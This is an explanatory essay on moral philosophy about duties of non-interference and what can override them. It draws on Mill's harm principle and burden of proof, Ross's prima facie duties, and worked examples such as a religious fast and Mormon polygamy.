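# Prima Facie Duties of Non-Interference and What Can Override Them

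## What a duty not to interfere is, and what it means to override one

A duty of non-interference is a moral duty to let other people act on their own choices, or follow their shared practices, without stopping, forcing or punishing them. Philosophers rely on it in arguments about religious toleration, laws against drugs and dangerous sports, patients who refuse treatment, and what a state may demand of its minorities. Few of them think the duty is unlimited. A man who is about to stab someone has no complaint against a bystander who grabs his arm, and an adult who pulls a toddler out of the road has nothing to regret. Philosophers disagree about what can defeat the duty, how strong a defeating reason has to be, and what the person who interferes still owes the other afterwards.

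Much of the vocabulary comes from two British philosophers. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may use power over a competent adult against his will only to prevent harm to others, a rule that later writers call the harm principle. In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross described duties that carry moral weight but can be overridden by weightier ones.

Suppose the members of a religious community fast for weeks on water alone. They regard this as the centre of their worship, but local doctors think the longer fasts are dangerous. A neighbour hears of it and wonders what she may do. Mill's first example of a public overstepping its authority also concerned diet. In it, a Muslim majority forbids everyone in the country to eat pork.

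### Interference, persuasion and refusing to help

Interference means preventing, compelling or penalising what another person or group does. The neighbour prevents the fast if she locks the fasters out of their prayer hall, compels them if she forces food into their mouths, and penalises them if she gets the council to fine them. Handing out a leaflet on starvation or arguing with the fasters is not interference, because it leaves the decision with them, and they can hear every argument and still go on fasting. Mill drew the same line when he held that if another course would be wiser for a man, or make him happier, that is a good reason to argue or plead with him, but no reason to compel him or make him suffer if he refuses. Lying to the fasters, however, does interfere. If the neighbour falsely announces that the elders have called off the fast, she bypasses the fasters' choice, which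 is a form of prevention.

Social pressure is harder to classify as interference. Mill counted the "moral coercion of public opinion" as a form of control alongside legal penalties, yet he also allowed people to think less of a man for his follies and to avoid him. His test was whether people meant to punish him or he was merely at a disadvantage because they used their own liberty to choose their company. By this test, a baker can stop inviting the fasters to dinner because they make dull guests without interfering with them. The shopkeepers of a town do interfere if they agree to sell the fasters nothing until they give up the practice. The test is sound in principle but hard to apply, since the shopkeepers can always claim that they are only avoiding customers they dislike.

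Refusing to help is not interference either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights*, a negative right entitles its holder to non-interference, while a positive right entitles her to some good or service. A neighbour who declines to drive the fasters to their shrine leaves them as free to go as they were before. If she had promised them a lift, her refusal is wrong because it breaks a promise, not because it interferes. Nor does a duty to leave the fasters alone by itself oblige her to protect them from someone else's interference. Mill thought people must sometimes answer for evils they fail to prevent, such as a death they could have averted, but he treated such cases as exceptions that call for more caution.

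### Being free to act, and having a claim that nobody stop you

"She has a right to fast" can mean that she does nothing wrong by fasting, or that other people must not stop her. Wesley Hohfeld, an American legal theorist of the early twentieth century, separated these two ideas, and philosophers still use his terms. A person has a *privilege* to do something if and only if she has no duty not to do it. She has a *claim* that someone else do or refrain from something if and only if that person has a duty to her to do or refrain from it.

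A privilege to do something and a claim against interference can each exist without the other. A woman walking on a beach has a privilege to pick up a shell, but a man who snatches it first does her no wrong, because she had no claim that he hold back. Thomas Hobbes imagined a state of nature, without government, in which everyone may defend himself and nobody has a duty not to attack.

Claims without privileges are stranger, and they matter more for non-interference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's example of a rowdy antiwar demonstration near a Remembrance Day service. The demonstrators may be acting wrongly, but breaking up the demonstration may still wrong them, because a right that protected only the correct choice would give its holder little to choose. Other philosophers explain such cases as a shift between legal and moral rules, in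 which the law permits what morality forbids. On their reading, the example does not establish any moral claim against interference while doing wrong.

A duty not to interfere with someone corresponds to that person's claim against interference, so whether a fast is wrong does not by itself settle whether others may stop it. A father who fasts until he can no longer look after his small children may well be doing wrong, but that alone does not show that the neighbour may force-feed him. The innocence of fasting also does not show that nobody may ever stop a fast. That conclusion requires the fasters to have a claim against being stopped, and an account of where that claim comes from.

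### Absolute, prima facie and actual duties

An absolute duty is one that no competing consideration can outweigh. Immanuel Kant thought the duty not to lie was absolute, even when a murderer asks where one's friend is hiding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) gives this as the clearest case in which Ross thought Kant had oversimplified morality. More recently, Alan Gewirth defended a single absolute right, every person's right not to become the victim of a homicidal project. That right is not absolute if it is ever permissible to kill one person to save a billion.

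An absolute duty of non-interference would forbid the neighbour to hold a fasting person's wrist even for a moment, whatever was at stake. Mill called a person's independence absolute only in the part of his conduct that concerns himself. His principle has no exceptions within that part, and most of the difficulty lies in deciding which conduct belongs to it.

A prima facie duty, in Ross's term, is a feature of an act that counts morally for or against it and settles the matter only if nothing weightier opposes it. The Latin means "at first sight", which Ross admitted is misleading, because the consideration is real and does not vanish on a closer look. Many philosophers now prefer "pro tanto", meaning "to that extent". An *actual* duty is what one ought to do after counting every morally relevant feature of the situation. Ross also called this "duty proper" and occasionally "absolute duty".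 The last name invites confusion with Kant's exceptionless duties, but an actual duty holds only for one act in one set of circumstances and can change when they do.

### Overridden, cancelled, or never in force

A prima facie duty can fail in three ways to settle what someone ought to do. Ross examined them for promises in *The Obligation to Fulfil Promises*, a lecture in his *Foundations of Ethics* (1939). His critic W. A. Pickard-Cambridge had collected cases in which nobody feels bound by a promise and concluded that promises bind only because keeping them has good consequences. Ross replied that the cases were of different kinds.

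In some cases, a weightier duty *overrides* the duty to keep a promise. Ross thought that a promiser might be excused if keeping the promise had become so exhausting that it would leave him unfit for much other useful work. In Ross's view, the duty to keep the promise would still exist, but a more stringent duty would override it.

In other cases, something *cancels* the duty by removing its ground. On Ross's account, a promise binds because another person is trusting the promiser to do something that person wants done. If that person makes it clear that he no longer wants it, no duty remains to be outweighed. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics*, had likewise treated it as generally agreed that the person who receives a promise can annul it.

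The duty also doesn't apply to situations outside its *scope*. Ross borrowed his critic's example of two sick musicians, one of whom has promised to put a new E-string on the other's violin before five o'clock. At a quarter to five, the violin's owner is plainly dying. Nobody thinks the promise still binds. Ross's explanation was that both men understood it to include the condition "if you are well enough to play". But if the promiser had broken the old string himself and promised to make up for the loss, he would still owe that to the heirs.

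A duty of non-interference can be overridden, cancelled, or absent from the start. Police who stop a procession to let an ambulance through override the marchers' claim to keep walking. A man who asks his friends to hide his cigarettes cancels, for that purpose, their duty to leave his things alone. A man attacking someone with a knife never had a claim against being stopped.

The difference shows afterwards in what people owe. In *W.D. Ross's Ethics of "Prima Facie" Duties*, Matthew Pianalto imagines that you have promised to meet a friend for lunch when your mother calls to say she has had an accident and needs a lift to hospital. You go to your mother, and you owe your friend an apology. If your friend had already called to cancel lunch, you would owe nothing. Ross thought that when we override a duty we should feel compunction, though not shame or repentance, and should somehow make it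 up to the person we disappointed. Philosophers call what remains of an overridden duty its moral residue. The marchers are owed something of this kind, but the smoker and the knifeman are not.

An overridden duty also limits how one may interfere. Since the marchers' claim still counts, the police should stop them only for as long as the ambulance needs, and should not make arrests if a hand signal would stop them. The bystander who grabs the knifeman's arm must observe limits too, but these come from a separate duty not to injure people needlessly.

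However, a debt does not always show that a duty has survived. Ross imagined a borrowed book that is destroyed before it is due. The duty to return it is gone, because nobody can return a book that no longer exists, but Ross added that the loss creates another duty, presumably to replace the book. One therefore has to ask whether a debt comes from the original duty or from a new one.

Philosophers called specificationists deny that anything overrides a right. They hold that a full statement of each right would include all its exceptions, so a right that seems to be overridden does not apply in that case. Critics reply with cases like one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which a starving man eats a pie cooling on your window sill. He may eat it, but he should apologise and pay for it if he can, which is hard to explain if you had no right to the pie at that moment.

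### The fast in four versions

**In Version A, an informed adult fasts by choice.** She has read the doctors' leaflet, knows that people have died, and continues. The duty to leave her alone covers her case, and nothing seems to cancel it. If the neighbour may stop her, something must override her claim, and the obvious candidate is saving her life. Mill denied that a person's own good could ever be enough to justify interference.

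**Version B: an adult fasts under a false belief about the danger.** He thinks that weeks without food do the body no lasting harm. This looks like a limit on the duty's scope if the duty protects a person's choices and he has not chosen the danger he is in. Where conduct affects other people, Mill required their "free, voluntary, and undeceived consent", and it is natural to require something similar where the danger is to oneself. But one could also say that he has the same claim against interference as any adult, and that the danger outweighs it until someone corrects him. Telling him the truth is not interference on either view. If he believes it and continues, his case becomes version A, but if he does not believe it, the case remains difficult.

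**In Version C, a parent makes a child fast.** The child seems to fall outside the scope of the duty. Mill said his doctrine applied only to people in the maturity of their faculties. *Existe-t-il des droits naturels ?* (1955), the French translation of H. L. A. Hart's essay on natural rights, likewise reserves the right against coercion and restraint for adults capable of choice. But the neighbour who steps in also interferes with the parent, an adult following the practice of a community. If parents have a claim to bring up their children in their own way, the neighbour has to override it, and may owe them something even when she is right to act.

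**In Version D, an adult wants to leave the community and the others hold her back.** They are therefore interfering with her. If she calls to the neighbour for help, she waives the neighbour's duty to stay out of her affairs, but she cannot waive the duty owed to the others, who want outsiders to keep away. Either her claim overrides theirs, or theirs never extended to keeping somebody against her will.

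### What grounds the duty, and how much it takes to override it

Settling any of the four versions requires knowing what grounds the duty. Mill based his case on utility, broadly understood to include people's permanent interests as beings capable of progress. Warren Quinn, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, held instead that because a person is constituted by his body and mind, he should have the primary say over what others do to them, whether or not this promotes welfare.

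The choice between these grounds affects whether someone who interferes owes an apology. Suppose the only reason to leave the woman in version A alone is that she is likely to manage her life better than a meddler would. Once it is certain that this fast will kill her against her own interests, that reason no longer applies, so the neighbour who stops her has not overridden this duty and owes her nothing on account of it. If the reason is instead that the decision belongs to her, it still applies when the neighbour breaks down the door. Saving her life would then have to outweigh it, and the neighbour would still owe her an apology.

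The versions also depend on how much it takes to override the duty, which philosophers call its stringency. Stringency can vary widely even among duties of the same kind. Ross compared a promise to visit a sick friend who longs for company with a promise to join a theatre party that will hardly notice one's absence. Both promises bind if nothing competes with them, but the duty to help accident victims overrides the second much more easily. Claims against interference presumably vary too, depending on how important the fast is to the person keeping it and what the neighbour proposes to do. It should take less to justify delaying a fast by an hour while a doctor examines the person fasting than to justify confining her to a ward until she eats.

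## Mill's protected sphere and his burden of proof, 1848 to 1859

Mill had the main parts of his view in place eleven years before *On Liberty*. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he drew "a circle around every individual human being" that no government may overstep, whether one person, a few or the majority rules. Outside the circle, a government may sometimes forbid things, but those who want the prohibition must justify it. The neighbour who wants the council to fine the fasters would have to show that long fasts lie outside the circle, and then that a fine does enough good to justify its effect on those who pay it.

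### The circle and the burden outside it

The circle covers whatever part of an adult's life does not affect other people's interests, or affects them only by example. Mill thought that nobody with the least regard for human freedom or dignity would deny that some such space exists, so only its size was open to argument. In his view, people may criticise each other's conduct inside the circle as forcefully as they can, and the more thoughtful often have a duty to do so, but they may not compel anyone to conform.

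Much of what people do affects others and so falls outside the protected sphere. Even there, Mill held, the burden of proof is always on the defenders of a legal prohibition, because restraint is irksome and "always tends, pro tanto, to starve the development" of some faculty of body or mind. He uses "pro tanto" in the same sense as present-day ethicists. A law against dumping waste in a river, for example, starves somebody's faculties a little, and that harm remains even though the benefit of clean water outweighs it.

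Mill placed a heavy burden of proof on prohibitions. He wrote that scarcely any usefulness short of absolute necessity will justify one unless people of ordinary good intentions already believe, or can come to believe, that they ought not to want the forbidden thing. He held that obeying a law against one's conscience involves some of the degradation of slavery. A "merely constructive or presumptive injury", such as the supposed weakening of the nation by a man who drinks at home, is not enough to justify a prohibition either.

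The appeal to the general conscience weakens the protection of minorities. If most of a town thinks fasting is wicked, a ban on fasting will seem right to the consciences of nearly everybody except the fasters, so its defenders will have less to prove when the fasters most need protection. Mill knew that majorities are ready to impose their opinions and even their tastes as law, and he thought individuals needed more protection in a democracy than elsewhere, because a person oppressed by the public has no rival power to appeal to. That protection has to come from the circle, since a burden of proof does little to protect people when those judging the case already agree with the ban.

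Mill called government interference *authoritative* when it forbids something, requires permission for it, or prescribes how people must act. Interference is non-authoritative when the government gives advice and information, or sets up a service alongside private ones and leaves people free to use either. A state may run hospitals without restricting private doctors, for example, or maintain an official church while tolerating other religions. Only the authoritative kind is interference in the sense of preventing, compelling or penalising. Mill added, however, that public services nearly always depend on compulsory taxes, so they usually involve compelling taxpayers even when no one is compelled to use them.

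### The laisser-faire maxim and its exceptions

Mill had other objections to government action that apply even when it compels nobody. He argued that each new function adds to the government's power and influence, and gives more work to officials who already have too much. He also thought that people with a personal stake in a business usually run it better than officials do. His last objection, which he counted among the strongest, was that managing their own affairs is part of a people's education. A people who look to their government for everything, he wrote, have "their faculties only half developed".

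Mill concluded that the burden of making a strong case falls on those who recommend interference. "Laisser-faire, in short, should be the general practice", he wrote, and every departure from it, "unless required by some great good, is a certain evil." He took an example of interference with no justification from France before the Revolution, where Roland, later a minister, had watched inspectors at Rouen cut up eighty, ninety or a hundred pieces of cloth, some of them for flaws in a few threads.

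The clause about "some great good" could mean that a great good removes the evil of interfering, or that it outweighs an evil that remains. Mill seems to have had both in mind. He introduced his exceptions as cases in which some of the objections to interference are "altogether absent", while those that never quite disappear "are overruled by counter-considerations of still greater importance". Mill thus distinguished a duty that does not apply from one that is overridden, some eighty years before Ross.

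The first exceptions concern people who cannot judge what is good for them. Buyers can judge bread, but those who most need education usually want it least, so Mill thought the state could provide it. He also thought the law could require parents to have their young children taught if schooling was free or nearly free, because parents who could do so and did not wronged both the children and their fellow citizens. But he opposed a state monopoly on education. The state could require people to know certain things, but not prescribe where or from whom they learned them.

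Mill wrote that the foundation of the non-interference principle "breaks down entirely" for infants and the insane. Some people objected that parents can judge for their child. Mill replied that the question then becomes whether to leave one person's interests wholly in another's power, not whether to interfere with someone's conduct of his own affairs. He wanted the law to keep children from overwork, because someone may force a child to do any work the law permits. He extended the argument to animals, and denied that cruelty to them was a domestic matter. But he refused to extend it to women, whom the Factory Acts had put under special restrictions along with the young. He argued that women could manage their affairs as well as men could, and that the obstacle was marriage law, which reformers should change instead of limiting women's hours.

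Lifelong commitments are another kind of exception. Someone who keeps to a course he is free to abandon probably finds that it suits him. We can't assume this of someone who bound himself for life, perhaps when young and without knowing what he was agreeing to. Mill therefore wanted the law to treat irrevocable contracts, above all marriage, with caution and to release people from them for sufficient cause. He discussed the extreme case, a contract to sell oneself into slavery, in *On Liberty*.

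The argument from personal interest also fails where the interested people do not run the business. Railway shareholders leave management to directors, whom they control about as badly as voters control ministers. Mill still preferred companies to the state, because he worried about officials having too much power and too much work, but he would not leave a monopoly unregulated. A household cannot choose among water companies, so its water bill is in effect a tax. He wanted the state to keep the right to set maximum fares on railways and canals.

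Mill asked for particular attention to his next exception, in which people know their own interest but cannot act on it separately. Suppose factory workers would all be better off with a nine-hour day at the wages they now receive for ten hours. A man who stops at nine hours alone loses his job or a tenth of his pay. If nearly everyone else stops at nine, he gains by working ten, because he earns the old ten-hour wage plus an extra hour's pay. Enough workers may do this to bring the long day back for everyone, at no higher wages than before. A law could then carry out the workers' own judgement instead of overruling it. Mill did not recommend such a law. He would have preferred shorter hours to spread by custom, with those who wanted a longer day free to work it. For those workers the law would be a restraint like any other, and the good of the rest would have to outweigh it.

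The remaining exceptions concern things that people do for others, or that nobody has a sufficient interest in doing. Even if people are the best judges of their own interests, they may not look after the destitute well. Mill wanted the law to guarantee subsistence to the poor, on terms less attractive than a self-supporting labourer's life. He wanted the state to plan colonies because colonization affects later generations, and to provide lighthouses because their owner cannot collect a toll from passing ships. He treated voyages of exploration and the support of scholars in the same way as lighthouses. Where people are too poor or too unused to acting together to build roads and schools, the government may have to build them, preferably in a way that teaches people to do without its help. Mill left the prevention of force, fraud and negligence off the list because everyone already accepted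 it.

In most of these cases the reason for leaving people alone is missing or weak, and the remaining objection to outweigh is that the tax is compulsory. None of them lets the state compel a competent adult purely for his own good. The lifelong contract comes closest, but people can still keep a bargain that a court declines to enforce.

### The two-step test in *On Liberty*

In 1859 Mill described his principle as "entitled to govern absolutely" everything that society does to individuals by way of compulsion and control. He excluded children and what he called "backward states of society", where he accepted despotism if it aimed at people's improvement and achieved it. His criterion was whether people could improve through free and equal discussion. Ten (1980), in *Mill on Liberty*, points out that Mill applied this criterion to whole societies, not to individuals, and did not set it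 very high, since he believed that all the nations he was concerned with had met it long before. In his view, the people he excluded did not yet have a claim to be left alone, so interference with them did not need a reason strong enough to outweigh one.

For everybody else, the fourth chapter gives a two-step test. The first step is to ask whether the conduct damages other people's interests. If it does not, or if it affects only adults who are willing to be affected, Mill saw "no room" even for asking whether interference would do good. Otherwise, society has jurisdiction, and whether interfering would promote the general welfare "becomes open to discussion".

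If any effect on others counted as damage, the first step would exclude very little, and Mill conceded that a man who ruins himself may grieve his family and be of less use to his country. He required a definite damage, a definite risk of damage, or the breach of a "distinct and assignable obligation" to someone. Society may punish a man whose extravagance leaves his children without support, but only for failing the children, since he would be equally to blame if he had put their money into the most prudent investment. Mill would punish a policeman for being drunk on duty, but nobody simply for being drunk. He again called any vaguer injury to society "constructive", and he thought society could bear it for the sake of freedom.

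Even when society has jurisdiction, it may have good reasons not to interfere. People sometimes behave better when left to their own discretion, and control can do more harm than it prevents. Mill wrote that in such cases a person should judge himself by his own conscience, and all the more strictly because nobody else will judge him.

Mill also said that if anyone does something hurtful to others, "there is a prima facie case for punishing him". In 1848 he had put the onus on the defenders of prohibition, even where conduct affects other people. The two statements are consistent if the defenders have to show harm. Once they have shown it, their case stands until somebody answers it, and the answer may be that the remedy would be worse. Mill gave liberty some weight throughout, even in the regulation of trade, which he thought lay wholly within society's jurisdiction. There he held that,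 other things being equal, leaving people to themselves is always better than controlling them.

### Losing to a fair competitor

In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill argued that damage to others is necessary but not sufficient to justify interference by society. Someone who succeeds in an overcrowded profession or a competitive examination, for example, benefits from other people's loss, wasted effort and disappointment, but society leaves him alone unless he won by fraud, treachery or force.

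Mill gave two explanations in the same passage without separating them. One is that mankind does better if people pursue their aims undeterred by the losses this causes their competitors. That belongs to the second step of his test, since the loss counts as a reason to interfere but is outweighed. The other is that "society admits no right", legal or moral, in disappointed competitors to be spared this suffering. That belongs to the first step, since it implies that such a loss never gave society jurisdiction.

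David Brink, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mill's Moral and Political Philosophy*, prefers to say that such losses are not harms in the relevant sense. He imagines a successful seller of widgets whom a newcomer with lower prices drives into bankruptcy. The seller is worse off, but people who trade in a fair market arguably accept that risk, and a competitor has a right only to a fair chance. Brink also distinguishes the weak claim that harm to others is a pro tanto justification for regulating conduct from the strong claim that it is a conclusive one. He finds that Mill accepted the weak claim and rejected the strong one. If so, the "one very simple principle" is not enough to determine when to interfere, and the principle of utility is also needed.

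Scholars disagree about whether a harm, for Mill, must violate somebody's right. Brink and Tunick (2024) think it must. *J. S. Mill on Harm Prevention*, a reply to Tunick, argues that every violation of a right is a harm but that people can also be harmed without one. The wording of *On Liberty* favours the reply. Mill said there that acts may be hurtful to others "without going to the length of violating any of their constituted rights", and that public opinion, though not the law, may then punish such acts. On this reading, the bankrupt seller has suffered a harm, but the general benefits of competition outweigh it. If a market stops producing those benefits, his loss is no longer outweighed and gives a reason to regulate the market. On Brink's reading, the loss was never a reason for regulation, so the case for it must rest on other grounds.

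It is less certain that harm is always necessary to justify interference. Mill allowed society to compel people to testify in court, to bear a share of the common defence and to save a life. A passer-by who lets a child drown has not left the child worse off than if he had stayed at home. Brink therefore takes the principle to permit interference that prevents harm to others, even harm that the person interfered with would not cause. This reading accounts for a duty to rescue but not for taxes, since one person's failure to pay for the army does no noticeable damage to anybody. Brink suggests that Mill meant to protect certain basic liberties of conscience and expression, tastes and pursuits, and association, and that a tax restricts none of them. Even this version has exceptions in Mill's text. Besides the exception for slavery contracts, he allowed society to prohibit public indecency,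 which offends people without injuring them.

### Whether a utilitarian can hold any of this absolutely

Mill rested his case on utility and declined any help from "abstract right, as a thing independent of utility". A utilitarian judges actions by their effects on happiness, so it is hard to see how one could refuse even to discuss forcing a man to give up drink if that would make him and everyone else happier. John Gray reported in *John Stuart Mill* (1979) that, on the traditional view, Mill was attempting the impossible.

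Offended feelings illustrate the difficulty. Ten cites the American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff, who remarked that a Catholic's mere presence may pain a devout Calvinist as much as a blow to the face. A utilitarian counts consequences, including such pain, but Mill refused to count it. He held that the feeling of someone offended by an opinion is no more on a par with the holder's own feeling for it than a thief's desire to take a purse is with the owner's desire to keep it.

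Ten concludes that Mill's case for liberty is not wholly utilitarian. On his reading, Mill absolutely excludes certain *reasons* for interfering and does not need an area of life in which the state may do nothing. The English judge Lord Devlin had objected that no conduct is so private that it is always beyond the law, and asked what society would be like if half the population got drunk every night. Ten answers that Mill could let the state act against drunkenness on that scale because of the damage it does, but the disgust of the sober half would add nothing to the case. Similarly, evidence that pornography causes crime would count in favour of a ban, but the majority's belief that it is immoral would not, even if the evidence alone were too weak to justify the ban.

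A duty of this kind is absolute against some considerations and prima facie against others. Neither the disgust of a million townspeople nor the fasters' own good could override the fasters' claim, but definite harm to one child might. On this reading, Mill does not contradict himself when he writes "absolutely" in his first chapter and weighs drawbacks against benefits in his fourth.

Mill's contemporary James Fitzjames Stephen thought that Mill's position betrayed utilitarianism, and called him a "deserter" from the principles of his upbringing. As Ten recounts, Stephen argued in *Liberty, Equality, Fraternity* that some acts are so grossly wicked that society should prevent and punish them even when it has no need to protect itself. He followed Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, in counting the pleasure that people take in the suffering of those they hate. Where an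 overwhelming majority loathes some private practice, that pleasure may be enough to justify punishing it. Ten agrees that a consistent utilitarian must count such pleasures, and takes Mill's refusal to do so as evidence that he was relying on something else.

Mill could reply with his theory of secondary principles, set out in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He thought people do more good if they mostly follow rules such as honesty and fair play than if they calculate the consequences of each act. Brink states two conditions for such a rule. Following it must lead to the best results generally, though not always, and people must be unable to identify the exceptions reliably in advance. Brink suggests that Mill could treat individual rights as rules of this kind. *On Liberty* contains the premise this argument needs, that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, "the odds are that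 it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place".

For example, suppose officials are considering suppressing 100 private acts. Suppression would do ten units of good in each of 40 cases and ten units of harm in each of the other 60, but the officials cannot tell which cases are which. Suppressing them all would do 400 units of good and 600 of harm, a net loss of 200. Leaving them all alone is better, although it gives up 40 chances to do good.

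But the rule holds only to the extent that officials cannot identify the exceptions. Rolf Sartorius, whom Ten discusses, used this argument to show that a utilitarian can support some absolute prohibitions, but he made exceptions for laws that require motorcyclists to wear helmets or forbid swimming after dark at unguarded beaches, because he thought those cases were easy to identify. On Brink's account, too, Mill wanted people to set aside a secondary principle when following it would clearly turn out much worse, or when two such principles conflict, so the duty is very stringent but not absolute.

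The figures also leave out the people who are offended. If each of the hundred acts causes others three units of distress, suppressing them all prevents 300 units, and the net loss of 200 becomes a net gain of 100. Ten's main objection to the utilitarian defence is that it makes the case for liberty depend on how strong and widespread a community's prejudices are, which Mill wanted to prevent.

A utilitarian might answer that ignoring offence is a good secondary principle. Mill came close to saying so when he warned against the "logic of persecutors", who hold that they may persecute others because they are right, but that others must not persecute them. Most Spaniards in his day thought Protestant worship a gross impiety, and Spanish law forbade it in public. An English Protestant who wants to suppress whatever scandalises him is relying on an argument that would also justify the Spanish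 ban. If every majority may act on its disgust, the damage over time probably exceeds the distress that suppression would prevent. That forecast is plausible, but Stephen made a different one.

Brink finds a second answer in Mill's view that some goods are of a higher kind than others. If thinking and choosing for oneself is a higher good, the rights that protect it outweigh any amount of irritation or spite. This deals with Stephen's pleasures of malevolence, but comparably important goods would still have to be weighed against each other.

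Ten seems right about what Mill wrote, since nothing in *On Liberty* suggests that enough disgust would ever justify a ban. Secondary principles are a better guide to what Mill could defend with utility as his only foundation. They support a strong presumption against interference that might give way in a clear enough case.

### Mormon polygamy

Mill tested his principle on Mormon polygamy, which he detested. Mobs had killed the founder of this new American religion and some of his followers, and neighbours had driven the Mormons out of their first settlements. By 1859 they were living in the desert, and Mill reported that many people in Britain openly said it would be right, though inconvenient, to send an expedition and force them to conform. He noticed that polygamy provoked fury when English speakers who called themselves Christians practised it, but not when Muslims, Hindus or Chinese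 did.

Mill had no sympathy with Mormonism, which he called the product of "palpable imposture", and he said that nobody disapproved of its marriages more deeply than he did. He objected to polygamy on the principle of liberty itself, writing that it merely riveted the chains of one half of the community and freed the other half from owing them anything equal in return.

Mill nevertheless opposed suppressing Mormon polygamy by force. He argued that the women entered these marriages as voluntarily as other women entered theirs. Custom everywhere taught women that marriage was the one thing they needed, so many understandably preferred being one of several wives to not being a wife at all. The Mormons did not ask other countries to recognise their marriages or to exempt anyone from their own laws. By moving to a remote place, they had already conceded more to other people's hostility than anyone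 could fairly demand. Mill believed they had been the first to make the place habitable, though Ute and Shoshone people had long lived in the region. He could see no principle except tyranny on which outsiders could stop them from living there under whatever laws they pleased.

Another writer had proposed a "civilisade", a crusade on behalf of civilisation. Mill agreed that polygamy was a step backwards, but he was not aware that any community had a "right to force another to be civilised". Those who objected could send missionaries and argue against the spread of the doctrine at home, but they could not silence its teachers. This is hard to reconcile with his first chapter, where he accepted despotism over "barbarians". Presumably he thought the Mormons could learn from discussion, in which case his principle would protect them. He discussed intervention between nations more generally in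 a separate essay.

Mill would tolerate the Mormons on three conditions: that they commit no aggression against other nations, that they give anyone dissatisfied complete freedom to leave, and that the people who suffered under their marriage law had not asked other communities for help.

The condition about aggression sets the scope of the duty to leave the settlement alone. A community that raids its neighbours would lose its protection only for the raiding. The neighbours could disarm it, but the raids would give them no reason to dissolve its marriages.

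Freedom to leave is also a question of scope. Mill derived the liberty of groups from the liberty of their members, and limited it to adults who have not been forced or deceived. A settlement that holds a woman against her will therefore cannot claim this liberty, because it rests partly on hers. His argument about lifelong contracts supports the same conclusion, since a woman's staying is evidence of acceptance only if she could leave. Mill did not say whether a wife is free enough if she may legally leave but has no money, several children and a desert to cross.

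The condition about a call for help matters for two reasons. A wife who writes abroad for help, like the woman whom the fasters hold back, cancels only the duty owed to her. But her letter is also evidence that the marriage was never voluntary, or no longer is. If so, her husband is harming someone who does not consent, which by the test of the fourth chapter opens the question of interference without settling it. Whether to send soldiers would then depend on whether they would do more good than damage. They would also override the claims of families who had harmed nobody, and who would be owed at least an apology.

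Silence is much weaker evidence of what people want than a letter asking for help. Mill had written in the *Principles* that because English law gave a husband whatever his wife acquired and compelled her to live with him, there was some ground for regarding everything she did as done under coercion. By that standard, a Mormon marriage could be as voluntary as any other and still not very voluntary, and a wife who could not freely refuse a marriage might not be free to complain about it either. The children of the settlement could neither leave nor write abroad for help. Mill's three conditions do not mention them, although in 1848 he had wanted the law to protect children even from their own parents.

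## Ross replaces absolute duties with prima facie duties, 1912 to 1939

Mill used a single ultimate standard, utility, to decide when interference was justified. Some seventy years later, Ross argued that no single standard settles what people ought to do. He thought that several kinds of consideration count in their own right, and that one can outweigh another without cancelling it. He developed this view against two simpler theories, one from Kant that made some duties absolute and one from G. E. Moore that recognised only one duty.

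### Kant and the murderer at the door

Kant held that duties of *perfect obligation*, such as keeping promises, paying debts and telling the truth, allow no exception in favour of duties of *imperfect obligation*, such as relieving distress. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that permission to lie to get out of a difficulty could not be a universal law, because everyone would come to expect such lies and they would stop working. In 1797 he held that one must not lie even to a murderer who comes to the door and asks where one's friend is hiding.

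Ross thought one may lie to the murderer in Kant's example, because the lie does so much more good than harm. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* quotes his objection from *Kant's Ethical Theory* (1954). Ross argued that Kant was mistaken to ask whether everyone could lie without considering the circumstances, because an act is right or wrong because of its whole nature. He thought the safe way to apply Kant's test is to ask whether one could wish everyone in exactly similar circumstances to tell an exactly similar lie. But this question is as hard to answer as whether the lie itself is right, so the test is not a short cut.

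Absolute duties can also conflict. Suppose the householder has promised to keep his friend's hiding place secret, and the murderer will take silence as a yes. The householder must then lie or break his promise. In *The Obligation to Fulfil Promises*, Ross avoided such contradictions by restating moral rules as tendencies. An act tends to be right in so far as it keeps a promise, but may tend to be wrong in another respect.

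### Ideal utilitarianism and Prichard's influence

Moore and Hastings Rashdall thought that our only duty is to produce as much good as possible, and that things besides pleasure are good in themselves. Ross called their theory ideal utilitarianism and made it his main target. Hedonistic utilitarians, who think pleasure is the only good, also assume that the right act is the one that produces the most good, so both theories fail if that assumption is false.

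Ross objected that ideal utilitarianism oversimplifies people's relations with one another. On this theory, the only morally important fact about a woman's neighbours is that her actions might benefit them. But she may also have made a promise to a neighbour or owe him money, or he may be her child, husband or friend. Ross thought each of these relations creates a prima facie duty. He also observed that someone who keeps a promise because he thinks he ought to is thinking "much more of the past than of the future".

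Ross owed part of this approach to H. A. Prichard, an Oxford colleague who published the essay "Does Moral Philosophy Rest on a Mistake?" in 1912. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ross took from the essay the ideas that ethical theory should agree with ordinary moral thinking and that rightness and goodness are distinct. Ross was also drawn to Prichard's defence of a plurality of obligations, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. When Oxford's chair of moral philosophy fell vacant in 1927, Ross declined to stand for it, partly because he thought Prichard was the better moral philosopher.

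### What Ross meant by a prima facie duty

In the second chapter of *The Right and the Good*, Ross defined prima facie duty as a characteristic an act has because it is of a certain kind, such as keeping a promise. An act with this characteristic would be an actual duty if it were not also of some other morally significant kind. Suppose a man has borrowed an axe and promised to return it today, but the owner is now drunk and threatening his own brother. Returning the axe would be the borrower's actual duty if it only kept a promise. But it would also arm a dangerous man, so it is a prima facie duty that the borrower ought not to carry out.

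Ross apologised for the phrase "prima facie duty" on two grounds. It suggests something that merely appears to be a duty, and it suggests a kind of duty, when strictly it refers to something that is not a duty but is related to duty in a special way.

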